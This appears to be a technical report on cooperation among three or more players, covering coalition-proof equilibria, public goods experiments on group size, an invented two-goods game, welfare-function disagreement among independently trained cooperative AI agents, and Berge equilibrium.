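The two multipliers do differ in how many players must deviate together to upset the equilibrium in which nobody contributes. *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory* (2024) calls an equilibrium *t*-strong if no coalition of *t* or fewer players can make all its members better off. At *r* = 2, two players who start contributing each go from 0 to 1/3, so the equilibrium is only 1-strong. At *r* = 1.2, they would each get −0.2. All three players have to contribute together to gain, so the equilibrium is 2-strong.

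A coalition's promise to contribute may not hold, since each member would gain by breaking it. A coalition-proof equilibrium therefore only has to withstand self-enforcing deviations, meaning those that no smaller part of the coalition would want to abandon in turn. Agreements to contribute fail this test, so contributing nothing is the most stable outcome at both multipliers, even though it gives the lowest total payoff.

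A finite two-player game always has a coalition-proof equilibrium if players may randomise. Any Nash equilibrium qualifies if no other Nash equilibrium is better for both players. *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory* notes that a three-player game may have no coalition-proof equilibrium.

The core, by contrast, assumes that coalitions can make binding agreements. A division of the group's total is in the core if no coalition could secure more for its members by acting separately. What a coalition can secure depends on what the outsiders then do. Suppose they contribute nothing:

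| Coalition | Can secure at *r* = 2 | Receives under full contribution | Can secure at *r* = 1.2 | Receives under full contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One player | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Two players | 2/3 | 2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Three players | 3 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If the other players stop contributing when a coalition leaves, no coalition gains by leaving, so full contribution is in the core at both multipliers. But if they keep contributing, a single player could get 4/3 by leaving at *r* = 2 and 0.8 at *r* = 1.2. The three players can't all receive that much, because the total payoffs are only 3 and 0.6, so the core would be empty.

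Furusawa and Konishi (2011), in *Contributing or Free-Riding?*, propose a version of the core for cases where participation is voluntary. In the public goods economies they study, this core always contains at least one outcome, but usually not an efficient one. *Preplay Losing Contracts* (2026) instead shows how players in an *n*-player prisoner's dilemma can change the game beforehand by signing contracts that make joint cooperation a strong equilibrium.

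### When any pair can take everything

Conflict between pairs is sharpest when the total payoff is fixed. In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Hughes, Anthony and colleagues (2020) trained agents on such a game, called Gifting. Three players each start with five chips of their own colour. On each turn, a player must give one of these chips to another player or discard it. The player with the most chips at the end wins a prize of 1, split between any players who tie for the lead.

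If everyone discards, each player gets 1/3. Two players who trade chips with each other get 1/2 each and leave the third with nothing. But a player who receives a gift does better by not returning it, so the two potential allies face a social dilemma between themselves.

The total is always 1, so every joint policy is a joint maximum. But any pair that can make a binding agreement can take the whole prize, and no division gives every pair the whole prize, so the core is empty. In the public goods game, by contrast, a pair that breaks away reduces the total. At *r* = 1.2, the pair gains 0.4 in total and the third player loses 0.8.

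Three agents that learned independently ended up always discarding. When the researchers replaced one of them with a program that copied another agent's gifts, the copied agent learned to give and shared the prize with the program. In another experiment, agents could offer each other contracts, which became binding when two offers matched. Two agents with this ability consistently beat a third without it. When all three had it, they competed to be in the winning pair.

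Hughes and colleagues also generated 1,000 symmetrical three-player games with two actions per player and a fixed total payoff. In 54% of them, one player had a policy that put the other two in a social dilemma, under the looser definition that doesn't require mutual cooperation to give the pair its highest total payoff. Of those games, only 12% met the stricter definition.

### The smallest coalition worth joining

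Schelling defines *k* as the smallest number of players who would be better off cooperating than if nobody did, assuming that everyone else continues to defect. He calls this the minimum size of a viable coalition. In the public goods game, if only *k* players contribute, each gets *rk*/*n* − 1. This is positive when *rk*/*n* exceeds 1, which is also when contributing a token raises the total payoff of a group of *k*.

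At *r* = 2, the minimum viable coalition is two of the three players. Those two get 1/3 each, while the player who stays out gets 4/3. At *r* = 1.2, the minimum viable coalition is all three players. Schelling points out that when *k* equals *n*, an agreement benefits everyone who signs it only if the whole group signs.

The two questions have the same answer because the game is linear: each token adds the same amount to the pot. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (Ye, Zino and Cao, 2026) describes a more general game in which the value of the good can be any function of the share of people who contribute. For example, if the good appears only once enough people have contributed, a small coalition's tokens may achieve nothing, while one more token would produce the good.

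Schelling also asks whether the absolute size of the coalition matters or its size relative to the group. Whalers who want a lighthouse need only enough members to share its cost, but whalers who limit their catch also need the number of whalers hunting without restraint to be small enough. In the public goods game, the answer depends on how the return from each token changes as the group grows. With *r* fixed at 2, the minimum viable coalition rises from 2 of 3 players to 16 of 30. If each token still returns 2/3 to every player, two contributors are enough in a group of any size.

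Cooperation can be more stable when more players are needed to make contributing worthwhile. Suppose players first decide whether to join a coalition, whose members then contribute whenever this raises their combined reward. At *r* = 2, a coalition of three is unstable because if one player leaves, the other two still contribute, and the leaver gets 4/3 instead of 1. A coalition of two is stable because if either member leaves, the other stops contributing, and both get 0 instead of 1/3. At *r* = 1.2, all three players stay in the coalition because if one leaves, the other two stop contributing, and the leaver gets 0 instead of 0.2. The players therefore reach the maximum total reward at *r* = 1.2, but only 2 out of a possible 3 at *r* = 2, where cooperation is worth more.

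In practice, people may not form the coalitions that would help them. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010), in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, tested several rules for coalitions in the laboratory. As the theory had predicted, few people joined when the rules required members to act for the full benefit of the coalition.

### How much people contribute

In the usual experiment, each person receives tokens every round and divides them between a private account and a group account. The return per token is the amount each member earns from a token in the group account, divided by the amount its owner would have earned from it in the private account. It equals *r*/*n*, so with three players it is about 0.67 when *r* = 2 and 0.4 when *r* = 1.2. When it is below 1, people who care only about their own earnings should contribute nothing.

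Most groups contribute a good deal more than that. Zelmer (2001), in *Linear Public Goods Experiments*, combined results from 711 groups and found that they contributed more, and so came closer to the joint maximum, when the return per token was higher, when they could communicate, or when their membership stayed the same throughout. The published version, which drew on 27 studies, also found a positive effect of group size, though it was significant only at the 10% level.

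The effect of group size is harder to interpret because it depends on whether the multiplier or the return per token stays fixed when a player is added. If the multiplier is fixed, each player's return per token falls, so a contributor loses more per token. If the return is fixed, a contributor loses the same amount per token, but the group gains more.

In *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (1994), Isaac, Walker and Williams varied group size while holding the return fixed. They ran 87 experiments with 1,908 students, who had 50 tokens in each round, usually for ten rounds. Most earned extra course credit instead of cash. The researchers also calculated how much the others must give, on average, for each token a player contributes, for that player to do as well as if nobody contributed. The study's average contributions in the table below come from *Cooperation in Small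 Groups* (Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton, 2013).

| Return per token | Players | Multiplier | Others' average gift needed to break even | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 4 | 1.2 | 0.78 | 18% |
| 0.30 | 10 | 3 | 0.26 | 26% |
| 0.30 | 40 | 12 | 0.06 | 44% |
| 0.30 | 100 | 30 | 0.02 | 40% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 3 | 0.11 | 43% |
| 0.75 | 10 | 7.5 | 0.04 | 44% |
| 0.75 | 40 | 30 | 0.01 | 39% |
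| 0.75 | 100 | 75 | under 0.01 | 38% |

At a return of 0.30, the minimum viable coalition is four people, which is everyone in the smallest groups but only 4% of the largest. The large groups contributed more than twice as much as the small ones. At a return of 0.75, two people are enough in every group, and group size made no discernible difference to contributions.

The multiplier alone doesn't explain these results. Groups of four with a return of 0.75 and groups of ten with a return of 0.30 both had a multiplier of 3, but the groups of four contributed 43% and the groups of ten contributed 26%.

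Students took part over several days, and the study counted anyone who missed a round as contributing nothing. In groups of four with the low return, up to 60% of decisions in the later rounds were missing, compared with 35–45% in groups of 100, so absence may account for some of the difference in contributions. But forty-person groups that played for cash in a single session contributed even more than those that played for course credit, so the high contributions in large groups don't seem to result from the method.

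Large groups can also do badly. Isaac and colleagues gave groups of forty a return of only 0.03, which again gives a multiplier of 1.2 and makes the minimum viable coalition 34 people. Contributions fell sharply over the ten rounds.

The break-even figure, 0.25 in the three-player game with *r* = 2 and 0.75 with *r* = 1.2, also appears in Capraro and Halpern's explanation of why people cooperate. They suppose that a player who intends to contribute believes each other player will do so with probability β, and will notice a change of mind with probability α and then withhold too. Withholding saves the player 1 − *r*/*n* but loses them an expected αβ*r*/*n* for each other player. Contributing is worthwhile if αβ exceeds 0.25 at *r* = 2, or 0.75 at *r* = 1.2. If others contribute with probability 0.8, for example, the player must think each of them will notice with probability above 31% in the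 first game and above 94% in the second.

Nax and Perc show that contributions can arise even among players who know nothing about the game or one another. In their model, a player becomes more likely to contribute if their reward rose after they switched to contributing. At *r* = 2, if two players switch in the same round, each one's reward rises from 0 to 1/3 and both become more likely to contribute again, although each would have done better by withholding. At *r* = 1.2, all three would have to switch at once to gain. This is a reason for contributions to rise with the return per token even though the Nash equilibrium stays the same.

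Nosenzo and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on what happens when a third person joins a pair. They assigned 364 students to fixed groups for ten rounds and gave each student 20 tokens per round.

| Return per token | Players | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 | 72% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 55% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 65% |
| 0.75 | 8 | 49% |
| 0.30 | 4 | 11% |
| 0.30 | 8 | 23% |

At the higher return, groups of every size began by contributing about three quarters of their tokens. Pairs stayed near this level until the last round, while contributions in the larger groups declined. The difference between pairs and trios was statistically significant, even though a token contributed in a trio benefited three people instead of two at the same cost to the contributor. Any two members of a trio together got back 1.5 for each token, so a joint incentive to withhold can't explain the difference.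 One possible explanation is that many people cooperate only as long as everyone else does, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who doesn't. However, groups of four contributed more than groups of three, though not significantly, so contributions didn't fall steadily as group size increased.

At the lower return, the larger groups contributed more, as in the 1994 experiments. The researchers couldn't test two or three players at this return, because contributing a token would have lowered even the group's total.

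To study much larger groups under laboratory conditions, Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2019), in *Public good provision by large groups*, connected four German laboratories over the internet. They wanted to test the economist Mancur Olson's argument that large groups are unlikely to provide a public good when each person's contribution makes almost no difference. Groups of 60 and 100 contributed in much the same way as small groups, even when a token returned only 0.02 or 0.04 to each member. For an earlier study by Weimann and others with the same group sizes and returns, Nosenzo and colleagues calculated the following averages:

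| Players | Return per token | Multiplier | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.02 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 2 | 13% |
| 60 | 0.04 | 2.4 | 20% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 4 | 23% |

Weimann and colleagues propose that contributions depend on how far the return per token exceeds 1/*n*, the level at which contributing breaks even for the whole group. They argue that a larger gap makes the advantage of cooperating easier to see, and a second series of experiments supported this. In the three-player game, the gap is 0.33 at *r* = 2 and only 0.07 at *r* = 1.2. But the gap can't fully explain contributions, because at a return of 0.75 per token it grows with group size, and contributions in the 1994 experiments did not increase with group size.

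Contributions usually fall as people play more rounds, but learning to withhold doesn't fully explain the decline. When Isaac and colleagues had ten experienced players play 60 rounds as a group at a return of 0.30, contributions fell from 51% to 19%, more slowly than in shorter games. People also differ widely within a group. By the tenth round in two groups of 100, more than a third of members were contributing nothing, while 15–20% were still contributing everything.

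Outside the laboratory, the effect of group size is less clear. *Smaller Saami Herding Groups Cooperate More in a Public Goods Experiment* notes that larger groups have cooperated more in some field studies and less in others, and that an analysis of games in 18 countries found no significant effect. Results may differ partly because researchers hold different things fixed. According to *Group Size Effect on Cooperation in One-Shot Social Dilemmas II*, larger groups cooperate more when each member's benefit from full cooperation grows with group size, and less when it stays the same.

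## A three-player game with two public goods

With one public good, a contribution helps all the other players, so a player only has to decide whether to contribute. If there are two goods and the players value them differently, a player who wants to help must also choose whom to help. The following game, invented for this report, is otherwise as simple as possible.

Three players each have one token, which they can keep, put into good A or put into good B. Each contributed token returns these amounts, whoever it came from:

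| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token in A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Token in B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

For instance, A could be a well near player 1's house and B a well near player 2's, with player 3 living halfway between them.

Each player gets back less than they contribute. Player 1 loses 0.1 by putting their token into A and 0.7 by putting it into B. Player 2 loses the same amounts with the goods reversed, and player 3 loses 0.4 either way. Keeping the token is therefore dominant, and in the only Nash equilibrium everyone keeps theirs and has a net reward of 0. But each contributed token takes 1 from the contributor and returns 1.8 to the group, so it adds 0.8 to the total. For player 3, the game is the same as the one-good game with a multiplier of 1.8, where each token returns 0.6 to each player.

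### Whom to help

Player 1's token is best for both other players in B, because player 2 gets more from B than from A and player 3 gets the same from both. Likewise, player 2's token is best for the others in A, because player 1 gets more from A than from B.

Player 3 has no such option. If player 3 puts the token into A with probability *p* and into B otherwise, player 1 receives 0.3 + 0.6*p* on average and player 2 receives 0.9 − 0.6*p*. Player 1 does best at *p* = 1 and player 2 at *p* = 0. A coin toss gives each of them 0.6, less than the 0.9 each could have had, and keeping the token gives them nothing. So no policy of player 3, mixed or pure, is best for both of the others, and the game has no Berge equilibrium.

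A token adds 0.8 to the total reward in either good, and both goods return 0.6 to player 3 and 1.2 to the other two players together. Player 3 is therefore indifferent between A and B whether it considers the total, its own reward, or any weighting of its own reward against the sum of the others' rewards.

Without player 3, the conflict disappears because each player has only one other player to help. Player 1 funds B and player 2 funds A. Each gives up a token worth 1 and receives 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2, for a net reward of 0.2.

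No joint policy is best for every subgroup, either. Players 1 and 3 together get 1.5 from a token in A but only 0.9 from one in B, so they do best when all three tokens go into A, for a combined net reward of 2.5. Players 2 and 3 do best when all three go into B. In the one-good game with a multiplier of 1.2, a pair gained by withholding its tokens, so its interest diverged from the group's. Here every pair wants all the tokens contributed, but the pairs disagree about which good should get them.

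### Many joint maxima

Every joint policy in which all three players contribute is a joint maximum. If *k* tokens go into A and the rest into B, player 1's net reward is 0.9*k* + 0.3(3 − *k*) − 1 = −0.1 + 0.6*k*. Player 2's is 1.7 − 0.6*k*, and player 3's is always 0.8.

| Tokens in A (*k*) | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.1 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
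| 2 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 1.7 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

Each player has two ways to contribute, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 joint actions reach the highest total, as does any randomisation among them. But if all the tokens go into B, player 1 gets −0.1, less than the Nash reward of 0. The same happens to player 2 if all the tokens go into A.

If players 1 and 2 each do what is best for all others, one token goes into each good and player 3 chooses between *k* = 1 and *k* = 2. Everyone then does better than at the Nash equilibrium, but player 3's choice moves 0.6 between players 1 and 2.

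A two-player game can also have several joint maxima that divide the total differently. In the two-player version, any way of contributing both tokens gives a total of 0.4, and putting both into B leaves player 1 with −0.4 and player 2 with 0.8. But two players who each do what is best for the other avoid that outcome and get 0.2 each. With player 3 present, the same rule doesn't determine how the total is divided.

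Raising player 1's return from a token in A from 0.9 to 0.95 is enough to make the joint maximum unique. Keeping the token is still dominant for every player, but a token now adds 0.85 to the total in A and 0.8 in B, so the total is highest, at 2.55, when all the tokens are in A. Player 1 then gets 1.85, player 2 gets −0.1 and player 3 gets 0.8. Moving one token to B would lower the total by only 0.05 and raise player 2's reward to 0.5. If the goal is to maximize the total, player 3 now has a reason to choose A, but A is still not best for player 2.

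### Exchangeable policies

The original two-goods game satisfies Lerer and Peysakhovich's assumption that cooperative policies are exchangeable, but not their further assumption that every joint maximum divides the total the same way. If player 1 follows a plan to put all the tokens in A while player 2 follows a plan to put them all in B, the total is still 2.4, and the plans differ only in how they divide it among the players. With the return of 0.95, both assumptions hold because there is only one joint maximum, but player 2 is worse off there than if nobody contributed.

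The second assumption matters because of how their agent, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, recognises a defection in a two-player game. The agent first learns a cooperative policy for both players by training on their summed reward. During play, it compares how much the partner's actual move and the prescribed move are worth to the partner, assuming both players cooperate afterwards. Lerer and Peysakhovich call the difference a debit. If the total debit passes a threshold, the agent plays selfishly for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, then returns to cooperation.

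Suppose an agent has learned that all the tokens should go into A, and it applies this test to player 2 in the original two-goods game. If player 2 puts its token into B instead, its reward rises from −0.1 to 0.5, a debit of 0.6. If it keeps the token, its reward rises to 0.6, a debit of 0.7. The debits are almost the same, although keeping the token lowers the total reward by 0.8 and choosing B doesn't lower it. The agent would therefore punish a player who is cooperating in a different way nearly as readily as one who isn't cooperating. It would never punish player 3 for choosing B, because player 3 gains nothing by it, even though that choice lowers player 1's reward by as much as player 2's choice of B does.

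Punishment wouldn't work on player 2 anyway if the target is all tokens in A. For the method to work, the partner has to be worse off during punishment than under cooperation. Player 2 gets −0.1 from the target, but can get 0 by keeping its token when everyone else has stopped contributing.

Without the second assumption, the players also have to settle how to split the gains. Lerer and Peysakhovich expect that the answer will often depend on context, such as which outcome is a natural focal point. A designer can adapt their method to another goal by replacing the summed reward in training, but still has to choose the goal.

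### Cooperative agents with different aims

Agents may all want a cooperative outcome and still disagree about which one. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) call this normative disagreement in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. They consider developers who train agents separately and then deploy them to interact. Each developer may choose a different welfare function, which scores an outcome by the rewards of everyone involved. Examples are the sum of the rewards and the reward of the worst-off player.

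This kind of disagreement can arise in the two-goods game with the return of 0.95, even between agents that both want everyone to contribute. An agent that maximises the sum of rewards wants all the tokens in A. One that maximises the worst-off player's reward, and doesn't randomise, wants one token in A and two in B, which gives the players 0.55, 1.1 and 0.8.

Stastny and colleagues use a version of Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which two people want to attend the same concert. If both choose Bach, they get 4 and 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each, and if they choose differently, they get nothing. Bach gives the higher total, but Stravinsky is better for the worse-off player. Deciding by a shared coin toss gives them average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which have the highest product, 4.5 compared with 4 for either concert. According to Garrido-Merchán, choosing between maximising the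 product and dividing the gains equally means choosing an axiom, so a better learning algorithm would not settle the matter.

An earlier draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, reports what happened when agents played this game repeatedly. The agents used a variant of approximate Markov tit-for-tat, and their target was either the sum or the sum minus a penalty for inequality. The table gives average rewards per round over 40 training runs.

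| Player 1's target | Player 2's target | Trained together? | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Sum | Yes | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Sum | Sum | No | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Less inequality | Less inequality | Yes | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Less inequality | Less inequality | No | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Sum | Less inequality | No | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Agents with different targets got nothing because one always chose Bach and the other always chose Stravinsky, not because they punished each other. Neither agent gained from the mismatch, so neither registered it as a defection or could respond to it.

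Agents can also end up with different aims when nobody has specified a target. The same draft tested LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), an algorithm in which each agent accounts for how its own updates will affect the other's learning. Different training runs settled on always playing Bach, always playing Stravinsky, or alternating between them. Agents from the same run averaged payoffs of 2.69 and 1.34, while those from different runs averaged 1.30 and 0.70, about half as much. Stastny and colleagues found that LOLA agents from different runs did cooperate with each other in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

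Disagreement is especially harmful in Bach or Stravinsky, because players who choose differently get nothing. In the two-goods game, agents with different targets would still contribute, and with the return of 0.95 the total could fall only from 2.55 to 2.4. The greater danger is that agents mistake disagreement for defection and stop contributing, which would reduce the total to 0.

Stastny and colleagues observed this mistake in a grid game where a red and a blue player collect coins. The players can collect some coins only by moving onto them together, and always doing so gives the highest combined reward but favours one player. An agent that penalises inequality therefore allows the other player to take a coin of its own colour now and then. Agents that maximised the combined reward sometimes classed this as defection and punished it. On a scale where 1 is the best possible result under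 one of the two welfare functions and 0 is a complete failure, agents with different targets scored 0.12 in one arrangement and 0.92 when the players swapped targets. Disagreement was therefore not always harmful, and the amount of harm depended on which player had which target.

### Agreeing on a target

In *Towards cooperation in learning games*, Clifton and Riché (2020) propose that developers agree on a welfare function before they deploy their agents. Each agent learns a policy that maximises the agreed function and punishes a partner that appears not to be doing the same. To decide whether to punish, it tests statistically whether the partner's moves fit a cooperative learning algorithm or are better explained by another policy. If the agents work as intended, neither developer gains by deploying a different one, and the developers don't have to agree in advance on what to do in every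 situation.

The agents cooperated with copies of themselves in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and in a grid game with coins. They were somewhat vulnerable to a partner that tried to defect undetected. In a 4,000-step prisoner's dilemma where both developers chose their agents strategically, the average rewards were −1.23 and −1.08, compared with −1 each for full cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. But every cooperative agent in these experiments maximised the sum of rewards, and the games had an obvious cooperative outcome, so the results don't show what happens when the developers disagree.

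Clifton and Riché leave open which welfare function developers should choose. They note that the sum is practical because standard reinforcement learning methods can maximise it directly. A product of long-run rewards doesn't break down into the step-by-step rewards those methods require. Developers might settle on the sum because it is easy to train on, even if they would prefer another division.

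Agreeing on the sum wouldn't be enough in the original two-goods game, which has eight joint maxima without randomisation. In an earlier draft, *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, Clifton and Riché note that several policies may maximise the same welfare function. Their coin game often had several equally good paths to a coin, and an agent could treat a partner that took a different path as a defector. They therefore trained agents to choose as randomly as possible among equally good options. In the two-goods game, the same approach would have each player choose A or B with equal probability, which gives everyone an average of 0.8.

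Symmetry is another argument for that division. The original two-goods game stays the same if players 1 and 2 swap places and A and B swap names. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that many authors want rules for choosing among equilibria to respect such symmetries. The joint maxima here aren't equilibria of a single round, but choosing among them by such a rule would give players 1 and 2 the same expected reward. If players 1 and 2 do what is best for all others and player 3 tosses a fair coin, all three expect 0.8. Unlike in Bach or Stravinsky, the players don't need to see the same coin, because no combination of contributions wastes anything. The symmetry argument no longer applies when player 1's return from A is 0.95.

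*Kant-Q* (2026) presents an algorithm that considers only joint actions in which everyone does the same thing, and picks the best of them. In a symmetric game this gives all players equal rewards, whereas aiming for the highest total can sacrifice some players. The two-goods game isn't symmetric in the sense the algorithm needs, because its players have different returns. Requiring everyone to do the same thing would put all the tokens into A or all into B, the two most unequal joint maxima.

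A more basic objection is that developers may not coordinate at all. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that if self-interested developers build their agents independently, a remedy that relies on all agents using the same learning algorithm is unlikely to help.

### Flexible agents

Stastny and colleagues suggest agents that accept more than one welfare function. Such an agent first checks whether its partner is pursuing another function on its list. If so, it picks again at random from the list, and it punishes only moves that fit none of the functions. In the coin game where agents with different targets scored 0.12, making one of the two agents flexible raised the score to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was flexible.

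But a flexible agent tends to end up with the outcome its partner prefers. The earlier draft by Stastny and colleagues illustrates this with a protocol for Bach or Stravinsky. Both agents announce which targets they accept, and they then pursue a random target that both accept. If there is none, each pursues its own preferred target.

| | Player 2 accepts only the sum | Player 2 accepts only less inequality | Player 2 accepts both |
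|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 accepts only the sum | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Player 1 accepts only less inequality | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Player 1 accepts both | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If both agents accept both targets, player 1 can raise its reward from 3 to 4 by accepting only the sum, and player 2 can raise its own from 1.5 to 2 by accepting only less inequality. If both do so, they get nothing. If the agents agreed about which outcomes were best and only needed to pick the same one, accepting every option would not lower their rewards.

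Stastny and colleagues argue that no design can fully avoid this trade-off. Suppose player 1 insists on the equilibrium with rewards of 4 and 1, and player 2 insists on the one with rewards of 2 and 2. Player 1 can't get more than 2, because if any policy earned more against player 2's policy, the second equilibrium wouldn't be an equilibrium. Likewise, player 2 can't get more than 1. An agent that does better than this against a stubborn partner must be using a policy that its partner could exploit.

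Agents could also learn from experience which welfare function to use. Levi, Lu and colleagues (2024) write in *The Danger Of Arrogance* that they know of no single function that works well in every game. In Bach or Stravinsky with rewards of 3 and 2, for example, the worse-off player gets 2 at either concert, so maximising that player's reward doesn't determine which concert they attend. Minimising the difference between their rewards leads them to choose at random, independently, which is fair but gives each only 1.2 on average, compared with 2.5 if one coin flip decides for both.

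Their algorithm tries several welfare functions over many episodes and favours those that bring the agent the highest reward. They tested it in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each gets −100 if neither swerves. Against a simple learner that adapted to it, the agent learned to pursue its own reward. Against a copy of itself, it learned to use a mixture of the two functions that consider both players, and avoided the crash. In another game, two agents that each pursued their own reward got −30 each. If only one did so, it got −6.24 and the other got −11.24, and if neither did, both got 0. Each agent therefore got more reward by adopting a welfare function that counts both players, whatever the other agent did.

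All of these experiments involved two players. In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (2020), Köster, McKee and colleagues studied 24 agents that plant and eat berries of five colours. Each agent gets a reward of 2 for eating a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. Four of the colours are each the favourite of six agents. Berries ripen faster when more of them are the same colour, so everyone gains if the group settles on one colour, but the agents prefer different colours. They still established conventions through trial and error, and some planted a colour other than their favourite when coordination required it.

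*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021) describes two obstacles to cooperation in the same berry game. Early in learning, agents hold back because too few others are working towards any one colour. Once most are doing so, agents are tempted to eat the berries and leave the planting to others. Players in the two-goods game face the second obstacle but have less reason to settle on one good. A mixture of colours slows the growth of everyone's berries, but splitting the tokens between A and B does not reduce the group's total, so the players would not raise it by resolving their disagreement.

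## When every player acts for the others: Berge equilibrium

In the two-goods game, player 3 had no policy that was best for both other players. Berge equilibrium makes doing what is best for the others a condition on all the players at once. It requires each player's reward to be as high as the other players can make it, whereas Nash equilibrium requires each player's reward to be as high as that player can make it alone.

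Let *t* be a joint policy, with *t*ᵢ as player *i*'s part and *t*₋ᵢ as everyone else's parts, and let *u*ᵢ be player *i*'s expected reward. Then *t* is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player *i* and every policy *s*ᵢ open to that player,

*u*ᵢ(*t*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ, *t*₋ᵢ).

It is a Berge equilibrium if, for every player *i* and every combination *s*₋ᵢ of policies open to the others,

*u*ᵢ(*t*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ).

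With three players, the Berge condition requires that no player would gain from a change in the other two players' policies, even if both changed at once. This is stronger than requiring each player's policy to be best for all the others, which only covers changes by one player at a time.

The idea comes from a 1957 book by the French mathematician Claude Berge, *Théorie générale des jeux à n personnes*. According to *Mutual support in games* (Colman, Körner and colleagues, 2011), Berge was then a visiting professor at Princeton, where John Nash was a colleague. In a 1961 review, the economist Martin Shubik called the book "of little direct interest to economists", which may have contributed to its neglect in the English-speaking world. A Russian translation appeared the same year. In 1985, the Russian mathematician V. I. Zhukovskii turned Berge's idea about coalitions into the condition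 above. Algerian mathematicians who had trained in Russian universities later brought the subject into French journals.

### Two players can swap rewards

Every finite two-player game has a Berge equilibrium if the players may randomise. With two players, the Berge condition consists of two inequalities:

*u*₁(*t*₁, *t*₂) ≥ *u*₁(*t*₁, *s*₂) for every *s*₂, and *u*₂(*t*₁, *t*₂) ≥ *u*₂(*s*₁, *t*₂) for every *s*₁.

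Now let the players swap rewards, so that player 1 receives *v*₁ = *u*₂ and player 2 receives *v*₂ = *u*₁. The inequalities become

*v*₂(*t*₁, *t*₂) ≥ *v*₂(*t*₁, *s*₂) and *v*₁(*t*₁, *t*₂) ≥ *v*₁(*s*₁, *t*₂).

These are the conditions for a Nash equilibrium of the swapped game. Nash's theorem guarantees that the swapped game has one, and that equilibrium is a Berge equilibrium of the original game.

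In the giving game, where the players give with probabilities *p* and *q*, the swap gives player 1 a payoff of 2*p* − *q* and player 2 a payoff of 2*q* − *p*. Player 1 now does best at *p* = 1 and player 2 at *q* = 1, so the only Berge equilibrium is for both to give.

Some two-player games have a Berge equilibrium only if the players randomise. Colman and colleagues describe a game by the philosopher Allan Gibbard in which two housemates each choose a colour for their bedroom. Player 1 wants the colours to differ, player 2 wants them to match, and each otherwise prefers white.

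| | Player 2 chooses white | Player 2 chooses yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses white | 2, 4 | 4, 1 |
| Player 1 chooses yellow | 3, 2 | 1, 3 |

In every cell, one player could give the other more by switching. If the numbers are rewards and not just rankings, it is a Berge equilibrium for both players to choose a colour by tossing a coin. When player 1 does this, player 1 gets an average of 2.5 whichever colour player 2 picks, so player 2 can't help any more by changing strategy. The same is true with the roles reversed.

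### Three players cannot

Three players can't simply swap rewards as two can, but they can pass them round a circle in either direction, so that each player acts for one neighbour. Each direction defines a new game. Colman and colleagues prove that a Berge equilibrium of the original game must be a Nash equilibrium of both new games. Nash's theorem guarantees that each new game has an equilibrium, but not that the two share one.

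A shared equilibrium would not be enough either, because two players might still be able to help the third by changing their policies together. Colman and colleagues therefore use a different set of two-player games, one for each player *j*. In each game, *j* pursues the sum of the others' rewards, and the others act as one player who pursues *j*'s reward. A joint policy is a Berge equilibrium exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium in all of these games.

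*Example of a finite game with no Berge equilibria at all* presents a game, first studied by Paweł Bytner in a master's thesis, that fails this test everywhere. Player 1 chooses between actions A1 and A2, player 2 between B1 and B2, and player 3 between C1 and C2. The rewards are:

| Player 3 chooses C1 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 2, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| A2 | 2, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 2 |

| Player 3 chooses C2 | B1 | B2 |
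|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1, 2, 0 | 0, 2, 1 |
| A2 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 2 |

In the tables, each player has one point to give away and must choose which of the other two gets it. Player 1 gives the point to player 2 by playing A1 and to player 3 by playing A2. Player 2 gives it to player 1 with B1 and to player 3 with B2. Player 3 gives it to player 1 with C1 and to player 2 with C2.

A player gets the highest reward, 2, when both of the others give that player their points. To check the eight joint actions, we can subtract each player's reward from 2. The mathematicians Corley and Kwain call this difference the player's "disappointment", and a joint action is a Berge equilibrium only if every player's disappointment is zero.

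| Joint action | Rewards | Disappointments |
|---|---|---|
| A1, B1, C1 | 2, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 2 |
| A1, B2, C1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| A2, B1, C1 | 2, 0, 1 | 0, 2, 1 |
| A2, B2, C1 | 1, 0, 2 | 1, 2, 0 |
| A1, B1, C2 | 1, 2, 0 | 1, 0, 2 |
| A1, B2, C2 | 0, 2, 1 | 2, 0, 1 |
| A2, B1, C2 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| A2, B2, C2 | 0, 1, 2 | 2, 1, 0 |

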